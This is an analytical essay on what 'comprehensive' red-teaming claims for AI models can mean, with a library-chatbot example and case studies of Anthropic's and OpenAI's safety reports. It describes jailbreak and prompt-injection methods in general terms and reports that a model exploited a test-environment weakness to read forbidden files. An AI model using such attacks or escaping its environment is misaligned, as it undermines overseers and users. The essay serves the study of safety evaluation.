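# What a claim of comprehensive red-team coverage can honestly mean

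## What red-teaming is and what a coverage claim says

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The large AI companies do it before they release a model, using their own staff, outside experts and other AI systems. They describe the results in a system card (Google calls it a "model card"), which is the safety report published with a model. Developers often call this testing extensive or comprehensive. Calling it comprehensive implies a fraction, the amount tested out of the amount that could have been tested, and a reader needs both numbers to judge the claim.

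According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the team that played the Soviet Union, while a blue team played the United States. Computer security borrowed the term for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network. Such a test has a clear end point because the hackers either get in or they don't, but the end point for a language model is a matter of judgement. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing and reported that the field had no best practices for red-teaming and no settled view of what it means to "break" a model.

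Official definitions have not helped much. A 2023 US presidential order, since revoked, described red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues object that this leaves open which flaws to look for, who should look for them and how to record them. They compared six exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that the testers differed in their goals, what they tested and how much they disclosed.

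Some red-teaming is largely automated. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry body, describes how Google DeepMind tested its model Gopher. One language model wrote questions, Gopher answered them, and a scoring program flagged the harmful answers. The exercise produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies.

### The terms, with a harmless example

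Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends novels. The librarians have forbidden it to reveal how any novel ends or what other people have borrowed.

A safeguard is anything that stops forbidden output. The library's chatbot has two. Its developer has trained the model to refuse questions about a novel's ending or a borrower's record, and a separate program, called a classifier, screens each answer and blocks any that reveals either. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past the safeguards. For example, a tester might put her question inside a piece of fiction and get the chatbot to name the murderer. If the same method works for nearly every novel in the catalogue and for the borrowing records, it is a universal jailbreak. This is much worse for the library, because an attacker can get nearly all the forbidden information by learning one method.

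Prompt injection reaches the chatbot through the material it reads. Suppose the library turns its chatbot into an agent, a system that can use tools and take actions, and lets it consult book reviews on the web. A publisher hides an instruction in one review, telling AI systems to put the publisher's book at the top of every list. The chatbot follows the instruction and gives a rigged answer to a reader who asked an ordinary question.

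Attacks that use the same technique form an attack family. All the fictional wrappings belong to one family, and attempts to get the question answered by asking it in another language belong to another. How finely to divide the families is a choice. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats jailbreaks as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and puts indirect prompt injection, the attack used in the review example, in a separate class.

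The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which an attack succeeds. That "or" causes real trouble. If the library's testers try ten times on each of 200 novels, they make 2,000 attempts. Say 30 attempts work, spread over 20 novels. The success rate is then 1.5% of attempts and 10% of novels, and both figures are correct. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count goals reached, such as novels spoiled, although the name suggests attacks. On that count, persistence alone raises the rate. If a single try has probability *p* of working, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

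1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, this comes to 98%. The 392 comes from a real comparison that they re-examined, in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, and another scored 31% with one.

A success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded falling success rates for prompt injection during 2025, which is compatible with the rate of about 50% that Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* gave for an attacker with ten attempts.

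### Coverage and its denominator

Coverage is the share of a stated set of things that testing has exercised, and the full set is called the denominator. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basic textbook of an international body that certifies software testers, describes one common measure. The tester sorts the possible inputs into groups, then divides the number of groups that at least one test has touched by the number of groups identified. The tester can therefore reach 100% without testing a group that nobody thought of, because that group isn't counted. TMAP's *Coverage, coverage type and coverage ratio*, part of another testing method, adds that the percentage has no meaning until it is clear which possibilities the tester is counting.

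For a language model, the obvious set to count is everything a user could type. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is a realistic size. A prompt of 50 tokens is two or three sentences long. The number of possible prompts of that length is

100,000^50 = (10^5)^50 = 10^250

A red team that sent a trillion different prompts would cover one part in 10^238 of these. Sending a million times as many would raise that to one part in 10^232.

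Most of those strings are gibberish, but even without them, coverage of inputs is in practice always zero. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, 10^50 prompts would remain, and a trillion tests would cover one part in 10^38. Gibberish also isn't always safe to ignore, since some known attacks add a meaningless string of characters to a request. Real prompts are often much longer than 50 tokens, and conversations have many turns. Models that also accept images and audio have, in the words of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "a very large attack surface".

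Any useful coverage figure must therefore count groups of inputs. In ordinary software, as ISTQB explains, testers expect the program to handle every member of a group in the same way, so one test per group is enough. For example, if a ticket machine charges half price below the age of 12, a test with a seven-year-old is a good substitute for a test with an eight-year-old, because the same line of code handles both.

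That expectation is much less justified for language models, because no line of code treats all fictional wrappings alike. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests many times on older open models, varying the setting that controls how random the answers are. The average success rate of a single try stayed near 20% over most of the range. But as randomness increased, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A tester who had tried one request would have learned little about the others.

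Combining lists also multiplies the number of groups. Suppose a developer lists 40 harms, 25 attack families and 10 languages, which make 40 × 25 × 10 = 10,000 combinations. Forty well-chosen prompts can include every harm, family and language at least once, so the developer can report 100% coverage of all three lists after testing only 0.4% of the combinations. The 0.4% figure is the relevant one if the weakness lies in one family used in one language for one harm.

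### What "comprehensive" can mean

People who call red-teaming comprehensive may be counting quite different things, and some are not counting against any total at all.

They may mean that they considered all the harms. The denominator is then a list of harms that someone chose. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current practice tends to reflect a narrow range of risks: harms that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have caused public controversy. CSET describes the choice of what to test as a prediction about how a model will affect the world, with the blind spots of any prediction.

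They may mean that they tried all known techniques. This is easier to check, since catalogues of attacks exist, but these go out of date as attackers invent new techniques. Coverage also depends on how widely the testers applied each technique. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing is still done only in English.

A third possibility is that they tested every part of the product. A chatbot or agent combines a model with filters, search tools and connections to other services, but CSET observes that most exercises test only the model. Microsoft's experience with Bing Chat, one of the Frontier Model Forum's case studies, is a good argument for testing the whole product. More than 20 experts first probed the raw GPT-4 model and listed risks. More than 50 then tested the chat product built on it, with its safeguards in place, and still found new risks.

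Often "comprehensive" just means that the testers worked hard. Hours, testers and prompts are easy to count, but there is no total to compare them with, and the effort may all have gone into one area of risk. Feffer and colleagues report that in the exercise that produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks, some testers under time pressure kept returning to the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Such an exercise may leave areas that are harder to attack completely untested.

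Finally, a reader may take "comprehensive" to mean that nothing is left to find. Developers do not always encourage this reading. The account of GPT-4's testing by 41 outside specialists, also in the Frontier Model Forum's collection, describes the testing as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

Suppose the library announces, "We carried out comprehensive red-teaming of our chatbot before launch." The table compares that claim with an invented record of the red-teaming.

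| Reading | What the testers did | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| All harms considered | Tested for spoilers and leaked borrowing records; nobody thought of bad medical advice | True of the list, false of the harms |
| All known techniques tried | Tried all 25 techniques in a catalogue from the previous spring | True as of that spring |
| Every part tested | Sent typed questions to the model; never tested the feature that reads web reviews | False |
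| Great effort spent | Worked 600 hours | True |
| Nothing left to find | Found no new failures in the final week | Unknown |

A borrower who reads "nothing left to find" where the testers meant "we worked very hard" will trust the chatbot more than the testing warrants, even though nobody at the library has lied. CSET sees the same mistake in discussions of AI generally, where people treat red-teaming as a guarantee that a model won't fail rather than an indication of how it might.

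### Presence and absence

No amount of further testing would remove the "unknown" in the table. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^16, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, a full test would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can try only a negligible sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra proposed to stop treating the mechanism as a black box and to argue for its correctness from its internal structure. A red team that only sends prompts and reads the answers can't do this, and it has a far larger set of inputs to cover.

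Taken literally, the remark is slightly overstated. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can try every input to a function if the set of inputs is finite, and that even a partial test proves the absence of bugs for the inputs it used. The second point is weaker for most chatbots because they choose their words partly at random. A prompt that draws a refusal today may draw a harmful answer tomorrow, so one clean result doesn't prove that even that prompt is safe.

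Red-teaming is therefore better evidence of weaknesses than of their absence. One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, even if later attempts to reproduce it by other means fail. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model could be robust or the red team could have looked in the wrong places. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls red-teaming effective at identifying vulnerabilities but warns that red teams sometimes miss them.

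An empty result is still useful. ISTQB, which repeats Dijkstra's point as the first of its testing principles, adds that testing does reduce the probability of defects remaining undiscovered. That is surely right, but it applies to any amount of testing, whether two people test for an afternoon or two hundred test for a year. If the library's testers try all 200 novels and the chatbot never gives away an ending, they have learned something about how often it would do so, at least when people ask the way the testers did. How much have they learned, and what claim weaker than "there is nothing left to find" does their testing support?

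## How safety reports argue that testing was thorough

The safety reports of 2026 rarely claim that there is nothing left to find. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model, and that it aimed to make them slow and laborious to find. The companies support these more modest claims with several kinds of evidence, which measure different things.

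| Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | How much effort the testers made | How skilled they were, what tools they had and how much their attempts differed |
| Computing time | How long automated attack programs ran | Attacks of a kind that the programs don't generate |
| Number of techniques tried | Resistance to those techniques, which are often public | New techniques |
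| Outside testers | What people outside the company found | What they lacked the time or access to try |
| Bug bounty (a reward for anyone who finds a flaw) | What a crowd found under the contest's rules | Methods that the rules or the software ruled out |
| Regression tests (old attacks rerun on a new version) | Whether earlier repairs still hold | Any attack that isn't on the old list |
| Fixed sets of harmful requests | How the model answers people who ask directly | People who disguise what they want |

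Some hours of testing are more informative than others. Among the companies that tested Fable 5's safeguards for Anthropic, 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established jailbreak techniques on a single task, writing ransomware, and failed. Trajectory Labs had built a working jailbreak against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the version that Anthropic launched. The five days are more informative because they ended in success, which gives a rough idea of how much work an attack takes. The 20 hours show only that getting ransomware would have taken those testers longer with those techniques.

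Testing with a fixed set of requests lets developers report results as a share of a known total. Anthropic sent Fable 5 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and about 97% of the answers were harmless. Anthropic also had the model try to write programs that exploit known weaknesses in a component of the Chrome browser, and the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. But these tests used direct requests, so the results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against an attacker trying to get past them.

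### What Anthropic tested before it launched Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, but anyone could use Fable 5, so Anthropic added safeguards against its misuse for hacking. A program called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier, which can block the answer. On most services, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead.

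Anthropic's launch post made three statements about attempts to get past these safeguards:

- An external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing.
- Outside red-teaming organisations had found none either on long tasks that the model carries out as an agent, although the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had made progress towards one in a short testing period.
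- In one partner's test, Fable 5 had not complied with any harmful single-turn cyber request (one message, one answer), whether or not the request used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

Details in the system card make the first statement much weaker than it sounds. Gray Swan, a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran the bounty with Anthropic in two parts. The 1,000 hours come from the public part, in which people attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards similar to Fable 5's, with the same classifier but a different probe, trained for Opus 4.8. By June 5 this contest had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". The launch post gives the estimate as "over 1,000 hours".

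A total of 1,000 hours for 100,000 attempts averages 36 seconds per attempt, so many were probably small changes to earlier ones. Only the private part of the bounty tested Fable 5 itself, and it drew 2,000 submissions. At 36 seconds each, these would total 20 hours, although the vetted participants may well have spent longer on each one.

The public contest produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task, and the private one produced none. Anthropic gave several reasons to be cautious about these results. Participants had no API access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. A determined attacker with API access could do both.

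A model may fail at a forbidden task because its safeguards work or because it isn't capable of the task, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic therefore tested its safeguards on tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, which makes it much more likely that a failure was due to the safeguards.

The statement about 30 public techniques is correct but easy to misread as meaning that Fable 5 refused every harmful single-turn request, which was false on the day of the launch. UK AISI had tested the same launch version of the safeguards and within a few hours had developed a jailbreak that got answers to single-turn questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. Both results can be true because the partner used techniques that were already public, while UK AISI developed its own. Anthropic did not name the partner or say how many requests it had sent. The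 system card contained the information needed to correct the misreading, but the main text of the launch post mentioned only UK AISI's progress on longer tasks.

With about two more days of work, UK AISI's testers extended their jailbreak to tasks in which Fable 5 acts as an agent, and sometimes got it to carry out several malicious steps in a row. They could not reliably get it to finish a long task, but they were working on changes that might achieve this, and they were still testing when Anthropic released the model. "No universal jailbreak" was therefore an interim result, and the testers had been getting closer to finding one. UK AISI also warned against using the time its testers took to compare Fable 5 with other models, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

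Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would hold for several days is more useful to a critic than any of the three statements in the launch post, because a test could show it to be false. Whether UK AISI's test did so depends on what "hold" means. The safeguards lasted a few hours if one forbidden answer counts as a failure, but they survived UK AISI's initial test if the attacker must reliably complete a long hacking task.

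Other testers also had partial successes. Trajectory Labs' jailbreak got Opus 4.8, running behind Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The company then spent about five days on a published attack method without finding a universal jailbreak, though it got some single-turn answers. Another company, ALICE, found the safeguards inconsistent in borderline cases but could not get the model to complete any of its tasks.

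Anthropic's own automated attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals. It could exchange up to 400 messages with its target, break a task into harmless-looking pieces and backtrack whenever the safeguards blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. That is plausible, but it means someone at Anthropic had to decide which successful attacks mattered.

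### How the caveat about UK AISI disappeared

News outlets had to reduce all this to a sentence or two. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reported both the 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak and UK AISI's early progress towards one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* mentioned the internal testing and the bounty, then reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. Its passage on the safeguards left out UK AISI. A reader would also naturally assume the testers had spent those hours on Fable 5.

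Anthropic soon dropped the caveat too. In its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it wrote that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had red-teamed the safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. Both statements may well be true, since the total includes work that the bounty figure did not. But three days earlier Anthropic had described UK AISI as making progress towards a universal jailbreak, and now it mentioned the institute only as one of the testers that had not found one.

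Quartz also omitted the caveat when it repeated the claims of thousands of hours of testing and no universal jailbreak. A journalist who had only the June 12 statement could not have known that anything was missing.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Within days of Fable 5's launch, people outside Anthropic claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. According to Anthropic, the hacker had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not defeated the separate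 classifiers that guard against the most serious harms.

A report by researchers at Amazon had much larger consequences. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

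According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about the report on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies also contacted the government that night and the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. That afternoon the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

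The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It had deliberately set the safeguards to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view Amazon had got into this margin without reaching anything dangerous. To support this, Anthropic gave the same problems to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

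Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and largely agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question people defending their own software would ask, and that the government had overreacted. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. An official added that the government did not see other models as national security threats, because they were less capable than Mythos.

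Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these particular flaws were easy to find, but much weaker evidence about the technique. If a prompt gets a very capable model to look for flaws despite safeguards that would normally prevent it, the same prompt might also work for flaws that only this model can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos, but its account describes no attempt to use the technique on harder flaws. It did report that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

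### What the episode contradicts

Amazon's technique gave access to one kind of behaviour, so the finding is consistent with the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic maintained on June 30 that no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 was known. The finding also does not show that the bounty results were false or that any of the 30 public techniques worked.

The episode should not have surprised anyone who had read the system card. Trajectory Labs' exploit of a flaw in Firefox was arguably a more serious failure of the same safeguards, and Anthropic had published that result three days before the government acted. The episode clearly contradicts only the claim that the safeguards had no weaknesses left to find, which Anthropic had not made. The launch post stated that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and narrow ones are easier to find.

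But other parts of the launch post encouraged that reading. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "made safe for general use" and wrote that its classifiers "prevent Fable from making any progress" on exploitation and other offensive hacking tasks. The evidence for the second claim was a graph of results from tests that, according to its caption, involved no attempt to evade the safeguards. An official who remembered the claim but not the caption would have had good reason to be alarmed by a model that wrote a working exploit demonstration.

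Whether Pliny's method was a jailbreak also depends on the definition. Under the usual broad one, it probably was, at least for the answers that really came from Fable 5, because it got past the model's trained refusals. In its reply to SecurityWeek, Anthropic used a stricter definition, under which a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something highly dangerous. The same test conversations can therefore contain many jailbreaks under the broad definition and none under the strict one.

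Anthropic published a detailed account of what its classifiers should block only after Fable 5 had returned. In that post, Anthropic classed the discovery of flaws that other models can also find as low-risk, and said that it expected to allow many such requests. This fits most of what Amazon found. But the post also classed exploit development as high-risk, something the classifiers should block, and there it made no exception for exploits that other models can write. Amazon's one demonstration arguably belongs in this category, depending on how much a demonstration differs from a usable exploit. Had Anthropic published these categories before the launch, both sides would have had something to check the finding against. (It has since proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks.)

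### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

UK AISI made more progress against OpenAI's models. Its researchers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying how effective the final version was.

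The six-hour jailbreak therefore worked against safeguards that OpenAI has since changed, and UK AISI had no result for the final ones. The updates may have fixed the problem completely or hardly at all. A reader who knows only that UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI responded to the findings might easily assume that someone had confirmed that the fix worked.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported running automated searches for universal jailbreaks with several methods, which took more than 700,000 "A100-equivalent" GPU hours in total. This unit expresses the work of different chips as hours on an A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. The searches would have taken one A100 about 80 years, or a thousand of them about a month.

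OpenAI then measured how much damage the best jailbreak from this search could do. It used CyberGym, a collection of tasks in which a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software, and ran the model under different conditions:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, nothing blocked | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards on | 10.0% |
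| Jailbreak, improved safeguards on | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, whereas some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but leave the model too impaired to be useful to an attacker. The last two rows show that OpenAI's repairs worked against this jailbreak. OpenAI wrote that the success rate had dropped to 0% "for this attack", and that qualifier is important because OpenAI had used the same attack to decide what to repair. The final test was therefore much like a regression test, and was unlikely to show how the improved safeguards would cope with a different attack.

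In every round of testing, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks as an agent, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each jailbreak before the launch, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

UK AISI may have succeeded in a few hours, where so much computing had achieved only 10%, partly because of its access. OpenAI let UK AISI read the exact wording of its policies and the reasoning of the program that checks the model's answers, and showed it in real time how the classifiers had labelled each message. Ordinary attackers would have to work this out by trial and error, so they would probably need longer. But access is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI could have given its own search programs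 the same information. UK AISI's testers may also have tried kinds of attack that the programs did not generate. Either way, the 700,000 hours were a poor guide to how hard the safeguards were to beat.

When testers have extensive access, their successes are somewhat less representative of real attacks, but a failure to break the safeguards is much stronger evidence that the safeguards are strong. If UK AISI had found nothing in GPT-5.6 while reading the checking program's reasoning, that would have been far better evidence than a failure by bounty hunters who couldn't go back a step after being blocked.

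Four private red-teaming organisations had similar access to GPT-5.6 and tested it for more than a month, starting on June 3. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all their findings before the launch, but did not state how many there were or how serious they had been. The repairs may have covered most of what a competent attacker would find if there were three findings, but many more problems probably remain if there were three hundred.

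OpenAI also called GPT-5.6's safeguards its "most comprehensive safeguard stack to date". That compares them with OpenAI's earlier safeguards but doesn't indicate how many attacks they stop. OpenAI's test of its monitoring system is more informative. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the system caught 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. Unlike GPU hours, these percentages measure how much of a defined set of examples the system caught, though monitoring is only one layer of the safeguards and some of the examples were borderline.

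### Claims in later reports

The next reports from both companies mixed strong claims with cautious ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, described the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6. OpenAI cited offline tests, internal and external red-teaming, regression tests on jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and new rounds of automated attacks. The overview doesn't state how many attacks were tried, how many hours testing took or how many attacks succeeded, and leaves the details to the full system card.

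"More robust than GPT-5.6" is a modest standard, because UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round. A model that took the same testers a week to jailbreak instead of a few hours would easily meet it, and one that took a day might too. The regression tests aren't conclusive either. They are worth doing because a new version can bring back an old weakness, but a developer that has spent months repairing its safeguards against certain jailbreaks should expect to pass a test of those same jailbreaks.

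Anthropic worded its claim more carefully in its system card for Mythos 5.1, writing that its monitoring "did not find any instances" of the model deliberately underperforming, acting maliciously or carrying out long-term deception. This claim is about the model's conduct, not jailbreaks, but the same form would suit a claim about red-teaming because it states who looked and what they failed to find, without ruling out that they missed something. In the same passage, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach.

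UK AISI did not test that model before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The institute can still test a model after launch and report what it finds. But as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out, it is then too late for the developer to change the safeguards before the public gets access.

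Leaving out a strong tester can also make a safety report look better. The launch post's sentence about outside testers of Fable 5 had only one qualification, which was UK AISI's progress. If UK AISI hadn't tested the model, Anthropic could have truthfully written, without qualification, that no outside tester had found a universal jailbreak. That would have sounded more reassuring because there had been less testing.

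## What coverage measures in software testing

Most of the evidence in these safety reports is an amount of work with no total to compare it with. Ordinary software has an obvious total, the program's own code. Researchers were publishing on code coverage by 1963, and today's tools show programmers which lines their tests ran. Much research has also examined whether tests that cover more code find more bugs.

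### Three ways to cover one function

Suppose the library has a small program that decides how many extra days a borrower gets when renewing a loan. The rule is 21 days if the borrower has a good record or works for the library, provided that nobody else has reserved the book. Otherwise the borrower gets none. The programmer writes:

```
function renewal_days(good_record, staff, reserved):
    days = 0
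    if good_record or staff or not reserved:
        days = 21
    return days
```

The third line has a bug and should read "(good_record or staff) and not reserved". As written, a borrower with a good record can renew a book that someone else is waiting for, and a borrower with a bad record can renew any book that nobody has reserved.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run. A programmer might test the function with a borrower who has a good record, isn't on the staff and wants a book that nobody has reserved. This test runs every line, so statement coverage is 100%, but the function correctly returns 21 and the test misses the bug.

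Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests produce. The "if" condition can be true or false, and so far it has only been true, so branch coverage is 50%. The programmer adds a test with a borrower who has a bad record, isn't on the staff, and wants a reserved book. The program returns 0, which is also correct. Branch coverage is now 100%, but the program still has the bug.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. The whole expression after "if" is a decision, and its three yes-or-no parts are conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. For the borrower's record, this is only possible if the borrower isn't on the staff and the book is reserved, because in every other case this faulty program grants the renewal anyway. Similar reasoning for the other two conditions gives four tests:

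| Good record | Staff | Reserved | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 21 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 21 |
| No | No | No | 0 | 21 |

Three of the four tests fail, so the programmer can't reach 100% MC/DC without seeing the bug.

Testing every combination of *n* conditions takes 2^*n* tests, which is 8 for three conditions and 1,024 for ten. MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1, or 11 for ten conditions.

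MC/DC can still miss bugs, particularly when the programmer has left something out. Suppose the library also forbids renewing a loan more than three times, and the programmer forgot this rule. The code has no condition for it, so the tests can reach 100% coverage without trying a fourth renewal. ISTQB's method of counting groups of inputs has the same weakness.

### Why aviation requires the strictest kind

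The US Federal Aviation Administration approves airborne software under guidance called DO-178C, which requires MC/DC for the most critical software, whose failure could prevent a safe flight and landing. Such software often combines many conditions in one decision. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, while branch coverage would leave most of the conditions untested. MC/DC is a compromise that requires tests to show that each condition can change the result.

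Developers who follow the guidance write their tests from the software's requirements and then use coverage to find code that these tests didn't exercise. Such code may point to a missing test or requirement, or it may not belong in the program. Meeting the standard therefore gives good assurance that no large part of the aircraft's software is untested, but not that the requirements are complete or correct. A condition that compares an altitude with the wrong number may also pass if no test uses an altitude near the limit.

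### Does higher coverage mean more bugs found?

The best-known sceptical study is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code, and the tests their developers had written. From those tests they drew 31,000 random test suites (sets of tests) of fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured how much code each suite covered and how many small, deliberately planted faults it detected.

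Suites with higher coverage detected many more faults. The correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, depending on the program and the kind of coverage, where 1 means that coverage ranks the suites perfectly and 0 means that it is no help. But larger suites cover more code and find more faults, so Inozemtseva and Holmes then compared only suites of the same size. The correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for Joda Time, a program that handles dates, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft Office documents. In most same-size comparisons, it was low to moderate.

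Suites that ranked highly on statement coverage also ranked highly on stricter measures, so the stricter measures added little information.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share of faults each suite detected, counting only faults in code the suite ran. For HSQLDB, a database program, this share tended to be lower in suites with higher coverage. Some tests ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it. A test can run a faulty line and still pass because the fault has no effect for that input or because the test doesn't check the part of the result that is wrong.

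Some planted changes don't affect what a program does, so no test could detect them. Sorting these out by hand would have taken too long, so Inozemtseva and Holmes excluded every change that the developers' full suite missed, assuming it was harmless. This removed 35% of the changes in one program, and some of those were probably real faults.

They also suggested that the aviation requirement may increase costs without necessarily increasing quality. Their evidence is rather weak. Their strictest measure required every combination of conditions, which is similar to MC/DC but not the same, and their random suites rarely reached very high coverage. Under the aviation standard, coverage must reach 100%, using tests that engineers wrote to check specific requirements.

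Gopinath and colleagues, also in 2014, got different results when they compared 250 Java projects using each project's existing tests. They found a strong correlation between coverage and the detection of planted faults, and taking the number of tests into account didn't improve their predictions. Chen and colleagues, including Gopinath and Holmes from the two earlier studies, tried to resolve the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020).

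They concluded that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading. Programmers don't pick tests at random until they reach a set number. They write each test to exercise something new, so coverage rises with the number of tests. Holding the number of tests fixed therefore removes much of the variation in coverage, which is bound to lower the correlation.

Correlation can also understate how good a measure is when the question is whether a suite found one particular fault. Chen and colleagues examined a real fault that 23 of 6,068 available tests could detect. A suite containing a random tenth of the tests has a chance of about 1 − 0.9^23, or 91%, of including at least one of the 23. Nearly all such suites find the fault, so their results barely differ. Chen and colleagues calculated that even a perfect measure could have a correlation of at most about 0.56 with whether a suite finds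 this fault. This objection applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who counted thousands of planted faults at once, than to later work that used their method on single real faults.

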